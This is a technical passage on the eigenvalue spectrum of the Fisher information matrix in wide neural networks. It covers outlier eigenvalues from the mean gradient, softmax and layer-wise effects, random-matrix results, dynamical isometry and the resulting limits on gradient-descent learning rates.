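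The ReLU breaks nearly all of these symmetries. Only the rescaling of single units survives exactly, since doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. This leaves one exactly flat direction per hidden unit, or 2,000 in the example. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, measured what happens to the other directions by giving negative pre-activations a slope of $1-\varepsilon$ and increasing $\varepsilon$ from 0 (a linear network) to 1 (a ReLU network). Eigenvalues that started at zero grew like $\varepsilon^2$. This is because the gradients in a linear network have no component along a symmetry direction. The nonlinearity adds one proportional to $\varepsilon$, and $F$ contains its square.

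The test network had 20 inputs, one hidden layer of 20 units and 3 outputs, with Gaussian weights. The linear version had 60 non-zero eigenvalues. The ReLU version had 63 large eigenvalues, with a small gap between them and the rest. The small eigenvalues of a ReLU network are therefore not all caused by a small dataset, although most of them are not zero.

An exactly solvable case shows the same structure. Takeuchi, Takeishi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks*, treated the output weights of a network with one hidden layer as the only parameters and averaged over unlimited Gaussian inputs $x$ of dimension $d$. For a unit eigenvector $v$ of $F$, consider the function $\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot v$, the change in output per unit step along $v$. Its mean square over the inputs is the eigenvalue. In the limit of a very wide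 hidden layer, the leading eigenvalues and their functions are:

| Number of eigenvalues | Value | Functions | Share of trace for $d=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(2d+1)/4\pi$ | Length of the input, $\lvert x\rvert$ | 32% |
| $d$ | $1/4$ | Components of the input, $x_i$ | 50% |
| About $d^2/2$ | About $1/(2\pi(d+2))$ | Products such as $x_ix_j/\lvert x\rvert$ | 16% |

The remaining functions together account for the last 2 per cent. The dual-matrix calculation gives a largest eigenvalue of $d/(2\pi)$ with unlimited inputs. For $d=1000$ this is 159.15, compared with the exact value of 159.23.

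For 100 inputs, the dual-matrix formula gives this network 99 further eigenvalues of about 3.4 each. With unlimited inputs, there are instead 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.25 and half a million of about 0.00016. The 99 equal values reveal little about which functions the network responds to, because 100 inputs are too few to tell linear functions from more complicated ones.

### The shared mean gradient

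In high dimensions all Gaussian inputs have nearly the same length, so the function $|x|$ is almost constant. The direction with the largest eigenvalue therefore raises or lowers all the outputs together. Deep networks behave in the same way. The dual's leading eigenvector gives every input the same weight, and multiplying it by $J$ gives, up to scale, the average gradient

$$\bar g = \frac1T\sum_t\nabla_\theta f(t).$$

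In *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) identified this average gradient as the eigenvector of the outlier eigenvalue. Its squared length is the average of all $T^2$ inner products between gradients, which equals the formula for $\lambda_{\max}$.

Each gradient in the example has a squared length of 3,000. Gradients for different inputs have a cosine of $\kappa_2/\kappa_1\approx0.23$, so their average has a squared length of 709. If they were orthogonal, it would be only $3000/100=30$. The outlier comes from the combined effect of many weak alignments between gradients.

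The eigenvalues determine how much a small parameter step changes the outputs. A step of length 0.01 along $\bar g$ moves all 100 outputs by about 0.27 in the same direction. A step of the same length along one of the other 99 eigenvectors moves them by about 0.05 (root mean square), up for some inputs and down for others. A step of this length in a random direction typically moves them by 0.0004.

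Much of the agreement comes from the output layer. The derivative of an output with respect to an output weight is the activation that the weight multiplies, and ReLU activations are never negative, so raising an output weight never lowers an output. The agreement is weaker in the hidden layers because different inputs activate different units. Kühn and Rosenow solved the case of a network with one hidden layer, orthogonal first-layer weights and equal output weights. They found that the leading eigenvector of its Fisher matrix matches the mean gradient up to corrections of order one over the input dimension, and that about half of the eigenvector's squared length lies in directions that would not affect the output if the network were linear.

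The outlier eigenvalue grows with depth. In a very deep ReLU network at the edge of chaos, activation overlaps are close to 1 in most layers and the gradient overlap at layer $l$ is roughly $(l/L)^3$. The average of $(l/L)^3$ over the layers is about $\frac14$, so $\kappa_2/\kappa_1$ tends to $\frac14$. With many inputs and equal widths, the largest eigenvalue is then about $ML/4$.

### Centred networks

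The outlier of order $M$ disappears if the gradients for different inputs have no common part. Karakida and colleagues call a network centred if it has no biases and its activation function averages to zero over a Gaussian variable, as tanh and all other odd functions do. In such a network, two independent inputs have zero overlap in the first layer, so their pre-activations are independent. The average product of their activations is then the product of two zero averages, and the same argument applies at every layer. Each term in $\kappa_2$ contains one of these overlaps, so $\kappa_2=0$. The activation function must average to zero at the variance of the pre-activations, which odd functions guarantee.

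For a centred linear network with the example's shape and $\sigma_w^2=1$, $\kappa_1$ is still 1.5, and all 100 non-zero eigenvalues are 30 to leading order. The neglected terms of order $\sqrt M/T$ determine how far the eigenvalues spread, so the leading formulas give little further information about this case.

Centring the network does not prevent a large outlier eigenvalue if the inputs are alike. The recursions can start from any overlap between inputs, and for the same linear network an overlap of 0.1 gives $\kappa_2=0.15$ and a largest eigenvalue of 327. Photographs and handwritten digits usually share a mean image, so a tanh network without biases can still have a large outlier unless that mean is subtracted from the data first.

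### Simulations

Karakida and colleagues compared the three formulas with random networks of $L=3$ weight layers, one output and equal widths. They used $T=100$ Gaussian inputs and averaged over 100 random draws at each width.

| Nonlinearity | $\sigma_w^2$ | $\sigma_b^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 3 | 0.64 |
| ReLU | 2 | 0.1 |
| None (linear) | 1 | 0.1 |

All three statistics matched the theory very well for wide networks, and the mean matched it even for narrow ones. The agreement was equally good when the width was fixed and the number of inputs varied. The mean is the easiest of the three to predict because it depends only on the sizes of activations and gradients, not on their overlaps.

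Their ReLU networks differ from the running example in having biases. The biases add the same term for every input, which raises the predicted largest eigenvalue at width 1,000 from 709 to 826. In the linear networks, the biases are the only source of the outlier eigenvalue, and the prediction is 330.

A second experiment supports the mean-gradient explanation. In 100 draws of ReLU networks with the running example's variances and $T=M$, Karakida and colleagues subtracted the mean output over all inputs from each output, which removes $\bar g$ from every gradient. With this change, the largest eigenvalue no longer grew with width.

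These experiments test the infinite-width approximation well. They don't show whether the theory holds for real data, since the inputs had exactly the distribution it assumes. They also cover only shallow networks, and finite-width errors grow with depth.

### Several outputs

With $C$ outputs, the dual becomes a $CT$-by-$CT$ matrix with one $T$-by-$T$ block for each pair of outputs. Each diagonal block is the matrix for a single output. The off-diagonal blocks contain sums of products of independent output weights. These products average to zero, leaving terms of order $\sqrt M/T$. If $C$ stays fixed while $M$ grows, the off-diagonal blocks are negligible and the spectrum is $C$ copies of the single-output spectrum.

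With $C$ outputs, the mean eigenvalue is $C\kappa_1/M$ and the second moment is also $C$ times larger than with one output, but the largest eigenvalue does not change. There are $C$ outliers, one for each output's mean gradient. With ten outputs, the running example would have ten outliers near 709, 990 eigenvalues near 23 and a mean of 0.015.

At finite width the copies are not exactly equal. Karakida and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of 100 tanh networks with ten outputs and a width of only 200. The large eigenvalues formed a separate group around the predicted value instead of a single spike, and that group disappeared when the ten largest eigenvalues of each network were removed.

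When the number of outputs grows in proportion to the width, the small blocks add up and the argument fails. In that case, Karakida and colleagues could only show that the largest eigenvalue lies between order $M$ and order $M^2$. A language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens may well have more outputs than units per layer, so it should not be assumed to have $C$ identical outliers.

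### Softmax outputs

Classifiers usually turn their outputs into probabilities $g_k$ with a softmax. The Fisher matrix then contains an extra $C$-by-$C$ matrix for each input:

$$F_{\text{soft}} = \frac1T\sum_t\sum_{k,k'}\nabla_\theta f_k(t)\;Q_t(k,k')\;\nabla_\theta f_{k'}(t)^{\top}, \qquad Q_t(k,k') = g_k\,\mathbb 1[k=k'] - g_k\,g_{k'},$$

where the probabilities are those for input $t$. No eigenvalue of $Q_t$ exceeds 1, so the softmax can only shrink the eigenvalues of $F$.

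The mean gradients again show where the outliers are. They have squared length $\lambda_{\max}$ and are nearly orthogonal for different outputs. Replace each gradient in the formula by the mean gradient of its output, which is a fair approximation for the outliers when there are many inputs. The non-zero eigenvalues are then

$$\lambda_{\max}\times\text{the eigenvalues of }\bar Q, \qquad \bar Q = \frac1T\sum_tQ_t .$$

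This explains why softmax outliers spread out. If an untrained network gave ten classes equal probability on every input, $\bar Q$ would have nine eigenvalues of $\frac1{10}$, and the example would have nine outliers near 71. Untrained networks usually give some classes higher probability than others, so the eigenvalues of $\bar Q$ differ, and so do the outliers. In Karakida and colleagues' simulations of tanh networks with ten classes and width 1,000, the large eigenvalues varied widely.

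There are $C-1$ of these outliers, because adding the same number to every output does not change the softmax. Every $Q_t$ therefore has a zero eigenvalue in that direction, and so does $\bar Q$. Karakida and colleagues stated that there are $C$, which is one too many when $T$ is large. Kühn and Rosenow found the lower count in a simulated network with three classes, where two outliers appeared. With two classes, the formula reduces to

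$$F_{\text{soft}} = \frac1T\sum_t g_1g_2\,\nabla_\theta(f_1-f_2)\,\nabla_\theta(f_1-f_2)^{\top},$$

which clearly has only one mean gradient. If the running example had two outputs and a softmax, its single outlier would average a little over 200 across random draws, compared with 354 if every prediction were evenly split.

The mean and second moment follow from the dual as before:

$$m_\lambda \approx \frac{\kappa_1}{M}\Big(1-\frac1T\sum_{t,k}g_k(t)^2\Big), \qquad s_\lambda \approx \frac{\alpha}{T^2}\Big(\kappa_2^2\sum_{s\neq t}\langle Q_s,Q_t\rangle+\kappa_1^2\sum_t\langle Q_t,Q_t\rangle\Big),$$

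where $\langle Q_s,Q_t\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Anyone who takes the formulas from the published theorem should note two slips. It has an extra factor of $C$ in the mean, and it divides the $\kappa_2^2$ term by $T$ where the derivation gives $T^2$. For the largest eigenvalue, the theorem gives bounds instead of a value:

$$\lambda_{\max}\;\max_k\frac1T\sum_t g_k(t)\big(1-g_k(t)\big)\;\le\;\lambda_{\max}(F_{\text{soft}})\;\le\;M\sqrt{\alpha s_\lambda}.$$

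The simulated values at large widths fell in line with these predictions for tanh, ReLU and linear networks.

Unlike $F$ for regression, $F_{\text{soft}}$ changes with the predictions even if the gradients stay the same. As a classifier becomes certain, every $Q_t$ tends to zero. Karakida and colleagues trained networks of width 2,000 on two classes and saw the largest eigenvalue of $F_{\text{soft}}$ fall towards zero while that of $F$ hardly changed. A falling eigenvalue during classification training therefore does not by itself show that the network's internal representations have changed.

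### Layer-wise blocks

The part of $F$ that concerns only the weights of layer $l$ has its own dual, with $\tilde q^l\hat q^{l-1}$ in place of $\alpha\kappa_1$ and $\tilde q_{st}^l\hat q_{st}^{l-1}$ in place of $\alpha\kappa_2$. Its largest eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_{\max}^l \approx \alpha_{l-1}M\left(\frac{T-1}{T}\,\tilde q_{st}^l\,\hat q_{st}^{l-1}+\frac1T\,\tilde q^l\,\hat q^{l-1}\right).$$

For the three layers of the running example, this gives about 10, 200 and 499. Their sum, 709, is the largest eigenvalue of the full dual, because the full dual is the sum of the layers' duals and the vector of ones is its leading eigenvector. In the first layer, all 100 eigenvalues are 10 to leading order, and the vector of ones has no special role because independent inputs have no common part.

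The output layer has 1,000 of the two million weights but accounts for 70 per cent of the largest eigenvalue. Many approximations to the natural gradient set the blocks between different layers to zero. This leaves the mean eigenvalue unchanged and reduces the largest from 709 to 499, but the largest still grows in proportion to the width.

The blocks between layers are by no means small. One way to see this is through $\theta^{\top}F\theta$, called the Fisher–Rao norm, which some researchers have proposed as a measure of how complex a function a network can fit. For equal widths, Karakida and colleagues derived an average value of $\sigma_w^2(L-1)C\kappa_1$, which is 6 for the running example. But multiplying every weight of a ReLU network without biases by $s$ multiplies its output by $s^L$. Differentiating with respect to $s$ at $s=1$ gives $\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta f = Lf$, so

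$$\theta^{\top}F\theta = L^2\,\frac1T\sum_t f(t)^2,$$

which averages $9\times2=18$ in the example. The published formula counts only the three diagonal blocks, which contribute 2 each. The six blocks between different layers supply the other 12.

### The tangent-kernel parameterisation

The neural tangent kernel is $TF^*$ if both use the same parameters, but many kernel papers use different ones. They write each weight and bias as

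$$W_{ij}^l = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt{M_{l-1}}}\,\omega_{ij}^l, \qquad b_i^l = \sigma_b\,\beta_i^l,$$

where $\omega$ and $\beta$ are standard Gaussian variables, and they differentiate with respect to $\omega$ and $\beta$. The network computes the same function, but each weight derivative shrinks by a factor of $\sigma_w/\sqrt{M_{l-1}}$. Squaring this cancels the width in the inner product, and the kernel's entries for a single output become

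$$\Theta_{st} \approx \sum_{l=1}^L\Big(\sigma_w^2\,\tilde q_{st}^l\,\hat q_{st}^{l-1}+\sigma_b^2\,\tilde q_{st}^l\Big),$$

with sizes in place of overlaps when $s=t$. The width no longer appears, and the biases now count as much as the weights.

For the running example, the kernel's diagonal entries are 6 and its off-diagonal entries are 1.37. Its largest eigenvalue is $6+99\times1.37\approx142$, and the others are 4.6. These are the eigenvalues of $F$ multiplied by $T\sigma_w^2/M = 0.2$. With unequal widths or non-zero bias variance, the change of parameters also alters the relative weight of the layers, so no single factor converts one spectrum into the other.

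The largest eigenvalue is therefore of order $M$ per unit step in the ordinary weights $W$. A unit step in $\omega$ changes the network much less than a unit step in $W$, so anyone who calls a wide network sharp or flat needs to specify the parameters. In the running example, the ratio between the eigenvalues is a safer comparison, because the largest is 31 times each of the other 99 in both parameterisations.

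The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the others grows with the number of inputs. At $T=1000$ the kernel's largest eigenvalue would be about 1,376, while the leading-order value for the others stays at 4.6. In the kernel regime, gradient descent with squared loss and a small step size $\eta$ shrinks the error along each eigenvector at a rate of $\eta\lambda/T$, where $\lambda$ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the kernel. With 100 inputs, the network therefore corrects an error common to all its outputs about 31 times as fast as it learns the differences between inputs.

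## Finding the whole eigenvalue distribution

The mean, mean square and maximum of the eigenvalues of $F$ give a lot of information about the outliers but little about the rest, called the bulk. Training speed can depend on the bulk. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size of gradient descent, and at that step size the number of steps needed along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda$. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue, which the three statistics don't determine, therefore sets the total training time.

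A linear model $f = w\cdot x$ with $M=1000$ weights shows how much they can miss. Its dual matrix contains the overlaps between inputs. For independent Gaussian inputs, the Marchenko–Pastur law of random matrix theory puts its eigenvalues, up to a common factor, between

$$\big(1-\sqrt{T/M}\big)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \big(1+\sqrt{T/M}\big)^2 .$$

Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 900 leaves the mean eigenvalue at 1 and raises the mean square only from 1.1 to 1.9, but the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest rises from 3.7 to about 1,440.

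The law holds when $T$ and $M$ grow together at a fixed ratio. The formulas in the previous section instead apply when $M$ goes to infinity while $T$ stays fixed, so $T/M$ tends to zero and the range of eigenvalues shrinks to a point. This is why they predict 99 equal eigenvalues for the running example. Random matrix theory can recover the spread of these eigenvalues, but so far only in special cases.

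### One hidden layer

*The Spectrum of the Fisher Information Matrix of a Single-Hidden-Layer Neural Network* (Pennington and Worah, 2018) gives the full eigenvalue distribution for a network with one hidden layer. The input, the hidden layer and the output all have dimension $M$, which tends to infinity. The weights have variance $1/M$, there are no biases, and $F$ is an average over infinitely many standard Gaussian inputs. The activation function must average to zero over a Gaussian variable, which removes the outliers of order $M$.

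The derivation uses the moment method. The $k$-th moment of the eigenvalue distribution is the average of the $k$-th powers of the eigenvalues, which equals the trace of $F^k$ divided by the number of parameters. Expanding that trace gives a sum of many products of weights, and the terms that remain at large $M$ can be identified by counting graphs. Together, all the moments determine the distribution.

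The activation function enters only through three numbers:

$$A=\int Dz\,\phi(z)^2,\qquad B=\int Dz\,\phi'(z)^2,\qquad \zeta=\Big(\int Dz\,\phi'(z)\Big)^2 .$$

The published answer is a double integral, but it is equivalent to a simple recipe. Take any singular value $s$ of the output weight matrix and any singular value $t$ of the first weight matrix. Each pair contributes two eigenvalues to $F$, namely those of

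$$\begin{pmatrix} B-\zeta+\zeta s^2 & \zeta st\\ \zeta st & A-\zeta+\zeta t^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of a large square Gaussian matrix with this variance lie between 0 and 2. Setting $t=0$ gives $A-\zeta$, the smallest eigenvalue of $F$, and setting $s=t=2$ gives the largest.

For a linear network, $A=B=\zeta=1$, and the two eigenvalues are 0 and $s^2+t^2$. Half of all the eigenvalues are exactly zero, because the $2M^2$ weights describe a linear map with only $M^2$ entries. The other half are spread from 0 to 8, with no gap above zero.

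A nonlinear activation function puts a floor under the eigenvalues of $F$. We can write $\phi(z)$ as a straight line plus a remainder. The remainder is nearly uncorrelated between units, so it acts like independent noise and adds a constant to the diagonal of $F$. *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling* (Benigni and Paquette, 2025) describes this "linear + noise" picture as common to virtually every random-matrix model with a nonlinearity. The floor $A-\zeta$ is zero only for a linear activation function.

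The table compares four activation functions, all scaled so that $A=1$. The last column is the mean squared eigenvalue divided by the square of the mean, which would be 1 if all the eigenvalues were equal.

| Activation function | Smallest | Largest | Largest ÷ smallest | Mean square ÷ squared mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 8 | infinite | 3 |
| Error function (similar to tanh) | 0.086 | 7.51 | 87 | 2.36 |
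| ReLU, shifted to mean zero | 0.267 | 6.38 | 24 | 1.74 |
| $\big(z+\sqrt6(z^2-1)\big)/\sqrt{13}$ | 0.923 | 2.25 | 2.4 | 1.11 |

The linear function has the worst possible value in the last column, and the fourth function has the best. Pennington and Worah warn that the fourth may be too unstable to use because it grows so fast for large inputs.

Simulated networks of width 128 matched the predicted spectra well overall. Near the lower end of the spectrum, the simulations converged slowly as the width grew from 16 to 128, so simulating narrow networks can give misleading results for the eigenvalues that limit training.

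They also tested whether a better-conditioned spectrum helps gradient descent. They started a network at the weights that had generated its targets, added a little noise to the targets, and took one gradient step of the best possible length. Across two families of activation functions, the drop in loss closely followed the ratio in the last column. With noise of variance $\varepsilon^2$ and $P$ parameters, simple algebra gives an expected drop of $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2P$ divided by that ratio, so the experiment confirms the predicted moments but provides little evidence about a full training run.

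The running example violates several of the assumptions because it has two hidden layers, one output, 100 inputs and an ordinary ReLU, whose mean output is positive.

### Dynamical isometry

Deep networks need a different approach, and the results are for networks with dynamical isometry, meaning that all singular values of the input–output Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the last layer with respect to the input) are close to 1. Such a network roughly preserves the length of a small input change in any direction. This is a stronger condition than being on the edge of chaos, where the squared singular values average 1, so a typical gradient keeps its size, but changes in some directions can still grow or shrink a great deal.

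Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, worked out when this is possible at infinite width. They considered activation functions whose slope is either 0 or 1, and let $p$ be the fraction of units with slope 1. With Gaussian weights at the edge of chaos, the squared singular values after $L$ layers have variance $L/p$, and the largest is about

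$$\frac{e}{p}\,L .$$

A ReLU network has $p=\frac12$, so 100 layers multiply the squared length of a vector in one direction by about 540, although the average factor over all directions stays at 1. No choice of Gaussian variances prevents this growth.

Random orthogonal weight matrices preserve all lengths, so a linear network built from them has perfect isometry. A ReLU network with orthogonal weights doesn't, because each layer still sets half of its units to zero and erases those directions. Orthogonal weights work better with the hard tanh, which is linear between two cut-offs and constant outside them. If the signals are small, the fraction $p$ of units in the linear range is close to 1, and the largest singular value starts to grow only at depths beyond about $p/(1-p)$.

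In tests on CIFAR-10 using networks with 200 layers of 400 units, those closer to isometry learned faster with every optimiser tried, in some cases by orders of magnitude.

### F for a single input

In *The Spectrum of Fisher Information of Deep Networks Achieving Dynamical Isometry*, Hayase and Karakida (2020) showed that under isometry the eigenvalues of $F$ grow in proportion to depth, even though the gradient's size does not depend on depth.

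They took a network with $M$ units in every layer, $M$ outputs, orthogonal weights and no biases, and calculated $F$ for one input. Its dual is an $M$-by-$M$ matrix. Let $H_l$ be the dual of the first $l$ layers, divided by $M$, and let $D^l$ be the diagonal matrix of slopes $\phi'(u_i^l)$. Then $H_1=\hat q^0 I$ and

$$H_{l+1} = \hat q^{\,l} I + W^{l+1}D^l H_l D^l (W^{l+1})^{\top}.$$

The first term comes from the new layer's weights, and the second carries the earlier layers' contributions forward. Under exact isometry, the second term leaves the eigenvalues of $H_l$ unchanged. If every layer also has activation size $q$, each layer adds $q$ to the eigenvalues, so after $L$ layers all $M$ eigenvalues equal $qL$. They grow with $L$ because $F$ covers the weights of all the layers, even though the gradient for each layer has the same size at any depth.

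Under approximate isometry, most of the eigenvalues still equal the maximum. Suppose a fraction $1-p$ of the units in each layer has slope 0. Each layer erases that fraction of directions, and because the layers' weights are independent, the erased directions hardly overlap. A fraction $1-(L-1)(1-p)$ of directions survives every layer and has the largest eigenvalue. With $L=100$ layers and one unit in a thousand having slope 0, that is 90 per cent of the eigenvalues.

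Hayase and Karakida found the exact distribution for $L=3$. In an orthogonal-weight version of the running example, with $\sigma_w^2=2$ and 1,000 outputs, half the eigenvalues of $H_3$ equal 1 and the other half spread between 3 and 7. Their mean is 3, as it would be under isometry, but they are far from concentrated there. Their variance is 5, and it would be 10 with Gaussian weights.

The proof assumes asymptotic freeness, which roughly means that the eigenvectors of the weight matrices and those of the slope matrices point in unrelated directions. *Asymptotic Freeness of Layerwise Jacobians Caused by Invariance of Multilayer Perceptron* (2021) later justified this assumption for orthogonal weights.

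When a network trains on one input at a time, with the squared loss divided by $M$, the result implies that the largest stable learning rate should be about $2/(qL)$. Hayase and Karakida trained hard-tanh networks on 500 images from CIFAR-10 and 500 from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. In both cases, accuracy collapsed near a learning rate of $2/L$, the prediction for $q=1$.

The restriction to one input is severe. With several inputs, the dual has one block like $H_L$ for each input, plus off-diagonal blocks that link different inputs. The mean eigenvalue depends only on the diagonal blocks, so the prediction for it still holds. The prediction for the largest eigenvalue failed in simulations of width 100 once there were many inputs. The theory also needs about as many outputs as hidden units. With one output and one input, $F$ has only one non-zero eigenvalue, the squared length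 of the gradient.

### A bound from the Jacobian

Sokół and Park (2018), in *Information Geometry of Orthogonal Initializations and Training*, linked the Jacobian to an $F$ averaged over many inputs. Let $s_l$ be the largest singular value of the Jacobian from layer $l$'s pre-activations to the output. For regression, with an activation function that averages to zero and inputs whose mean is small, their bound reduces to

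$$\lambda_{\max}(F) \le s_1\,(s_1+s_2+s_3+\dots),$$

with one term in the bracket per hidden layer. A more isometric network has smaller $s_l$ and thus a lower bound, but the bound still grows with depth when every $s_l$ is 1.

The derivation assumes that $s_l$ is largest for the first layer, so the first layer's block of $F$ dominates. This assumption is plausible for deep tanh networks but wrong for the running example, where the output layer's block dominates.

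Sokół and Park describe $\lambda_{\max}$ as proportional to the largest squared singular value, but an upper bound does not establish proportionality. In 200-layer networks the correlation between the two was 0.64, so one accounts for only about 40 per cent of the variation in the other. Linear networks with orthogonal weights, whose Jacobian is perfectly isometric, had a much larger $\lambda_{\max}$ than tanh networks with inputs of the same size.

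A small initial $\lambda_{\max}$ also did not guarantee fast training. The more isometric of two tanh settings started with the smaller $\lambda_{\max}$ but trained worse. Sokół and Park partly attribute this to a rapid rise in $\lambda_{\max}$ during the first five epochs, which no calculation at the initial weights can predict.

### Which functions a ReLU layer responds to

The previous section's decomposition for the output weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer says more about the eigenvectors than any of these results. Takeuchi and colleagues derive it from the ReLU overlap function $f(c)$, which has the expansion

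$$\tfrac12 f(c) = \frac{1}{2\pi}+\frac{c}{4}+\frac{c^2}{4\pi}+\frac{c^4}{48\pi}+\dots$$

Multiplying this by $|x||y|$, with $c$ the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $y$, gives the kernel for two inputs. The constant term produces the function $|x|$, and the linear term produces the components $x_i$. The quadratic term produces the products $x_ix_j/|x|$ and slightly increases the eigenvalue of $|x|$. Setting $c=1$ gives the trace, and the first three terms make up 97.7 per cent of it. There is no cubic term because the ReLU equals $z/2 + |z|/2$, and its odd part, $z/2$, is linear.

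Ho, Takeishi and Takeuchi (2025), in *Approximating Simple ReLU Networks based on Spectral Decomposition of Fisher Information*, matched these functions to directions in weight space. The hidden units' incoming weight vectors all have nearly the same length. If the output weights are proportional to these lengths, the network computes a multiple of $|x|$. If the output weights equal the weights leaving input $i$, it computes $x_i/2$. If each output weight is the product of its hidden unit's weights from inputs $i$ and $j$, divided by the length of that unit's incoming weight vector, the network computes a multiple of $x_ix_j/|x|$. On the unit sphere, these functions are the spherical harmonics of degree 0, 1 and 2, which are the sphere's counterparts of the lowest frequencies in a Fourier series. Gradient descent should learn them in that order.

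In *Approximate Spectral Decomposition of Fisher Information Matrix for Simple ReLU Networks*, Takeishi, Iida and Takeuchi (2021) checked the original finite-width analysis numerically with 10 input dimensions, 10,000 hidden units and 100,000 inputs. As predicted, the spectrum had one very large eigenvalue, followed by a group of 10 and then a group of 54.

The groups appear only if the hidden layer has more than $d(d+3)/2$ units. For $d=1000$ that is 501,500 units, far more than the running example has. In a layer of 1,000 units, the eigenvalues of the linear term alone spread from 0 to 1 instead of all being 0.25. The higher terms act as noise and add about 0.09, so the bulk runs from roughly 0.09 to 1.09. Before rescaling, Pennington and Worah's constants give the same range, $A-\zeta$ to $A+3\zeta$, for the output-weight block of a ReLU shifted to mean zero, so the two theories describe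 the same matrix at different widths.

The decomposition leaves out the first-layer weights, biases and any further layers, and it assumes the input distribution is the same in every direction. Takeuchi and colleagues also have no complete solution for the smaller eigenvalues.

### Deep networks with many inputs

*Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (Fan and Wang, 2020) gives the main extension to deep networks with many inputs. It derives the limiting spectrum of the whole tangent kernel as the number of inputs and all the widths grow together at fixed ratios.

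Let $G_l$ be the $T$-by-$T$ matrix of activation overlaps in layer $l$, with $G_0$ for the inputs, and scale the activation function so that $A=1$. For $\sigma_w^2=1$, no biases and one output, the kernel has the same limiting bulk as

$$r I+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\zeta^{\,L-1-l}\,G_l, \qquad r=\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\big(B^{\,L-1-l}-\zeta^{\,L-1-l}\big).$$

The constant $r$ is a lower bound of the same kind as in the one-hidden-layer case. To get the spectrum of each $G_l$ from that of $G_{l-1}$, we replace every eigenvalue $g$ with $1-\zeta+\zeta g$, then apply the Marchenko–Pastur spreading for the ratio $T/M$. At infinite width, the second step leaves the spectrum unchanged.

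The leading formulas in the previous section put all 100 eigenvalues of a centred linear network at 30, and this result gives their spread. For that network $\zeta=B=1$, so $r=0$ and the kernel is $G_0+G_1+G_2$. With $T/M=0.1$, the three matrices have eigenvalue variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The matrices are correlated, which raises the eigenvalue variance of their sum to 1.4, around a mean of 3. Multiplying by $M/T=10$ converts the kernel to $F$, so the eigenvalues of $F$ have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of about 12.

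Fan and Wang tested the theory on networks with five hidden layers of 6,000 units, an arctangent activation function and 3,000 Gaussian inputs. The predicted and measured spectra agreed closely. They then tried 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 units per layer. The tangent-kernel prediction was accurate only after they removed the ten strongest principal components of the images, because the theorem requires every pair of inputs to be nearly orthogonal and raw photographs share too much structure. The theorem also requires a smooth activation function with mean zero, which excludes the ReLU.

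Benigni and Paquette handle much larger datasets, in which the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In this range, a network has just enough parameters to fit its data, so the small eigenvalues matter most. Their theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, bounded random output weights and an activation function whose slope has no jumps, so it excludes Gaussian output weights and the ReLU.

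Other results take the width to infinity first and then increase the depth. For ReLU networks, *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proves that the limit of $\frac14$ for $\kappa_2/\kappa_1$, given in the previous section, holds for any number of inputs. The bulk then shrinks to a single value, and the outlier is $1+T/3$ times that value. For activation functions normalised to mean zero, *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) shows that the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest tends to 1 as depth increases, provided that no two inputs are too close together. In both cases, the network must be deeper to get close to the limit when the inputs are closer together.

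None of these theorems gives the bulk for the running example, a ReLU network of moderate depth whose number of inputs is a tenth of its width. This matters little for a network of that size, because a computer can find all the eigenvalues of its 100-by-100 dual matrix almost instantly.

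## Setting learning rates, normalisation and natural-gradient approximations

The largest eigenvalue of $F$ limits the learning rate of gradient descent. In the running example it is about 709, so training should diverge at learning rates above roughly 0.0028. Some kinds of normalisation raise this limit by removing the outlier eigenvalues. Natural gradient descent avoids the limit by multiplying each gradient by the inverse of $F$, but inverting $F$ takes too much computation for most networks, so practical versions have to discard most of the matrix.

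### The largest stable learning rate

Suppose that the weights $\theta^*$ fit every training point exactly. The Hessian there equals $F$, so at nearby weights $\theta^*+\Delta$ the loss is about $\frac12\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$ and its gradient is $F\Delta$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (I-\eta F)\,\Delta_t .$$

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the displacement by $1-\eta\lambda$. The displacement shrinks only if this factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, so every non-zero eigenvalue requires $\eta<2/\lambda$. The largest one gives the strictest limit:

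$$\eta < \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}} .$$

For the running example, this is $2/709\approx0.0028$. At a learning rate of 0.003, each step multiplies the displacement along the mean gradient by $-1.13$, so after 50 steps it is about 400 times larger.

Momentum adds a fraction $\mu$ of the previous step to each new one. The displacement along an eigenvector then follows

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1+\mu-\eta\lambda)\,\Delta_t-\mu\,\Delta_{t-1}.$$

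Substituting $\Delta_t=r^t$ gives $r^2-(1+\mu-\eta\lambda)\,r+\mu=0$. For $\mu<1$, both roots have magnitude below 1 until $\eta\lambda$ reaches $2(1+\mu)$, where one root equals $-1$. Karakida and colleagues thus obtain the limit $2(1+\mu)/\lambda_{\max}$, extending LeCun and colleagues' 1998 result for $\mu=0$. With $\mu=0.9$, the example's limit rises to 0.0054.

LeCun and colleagues recommended a rate of $1/\lambda_{\max}$, half the limit, as the fastest. This removes the error along the leading eigenvector in one step, but in the example it reduces the error along the other 99 by only 3 per cent per step. A rate of 0.0027, just below the limit, reduces the error along all of them by about 6 per cent per step, so it takes half as many steps, but it leaves almost no margin for misestimating $\lambda_{\max}$.

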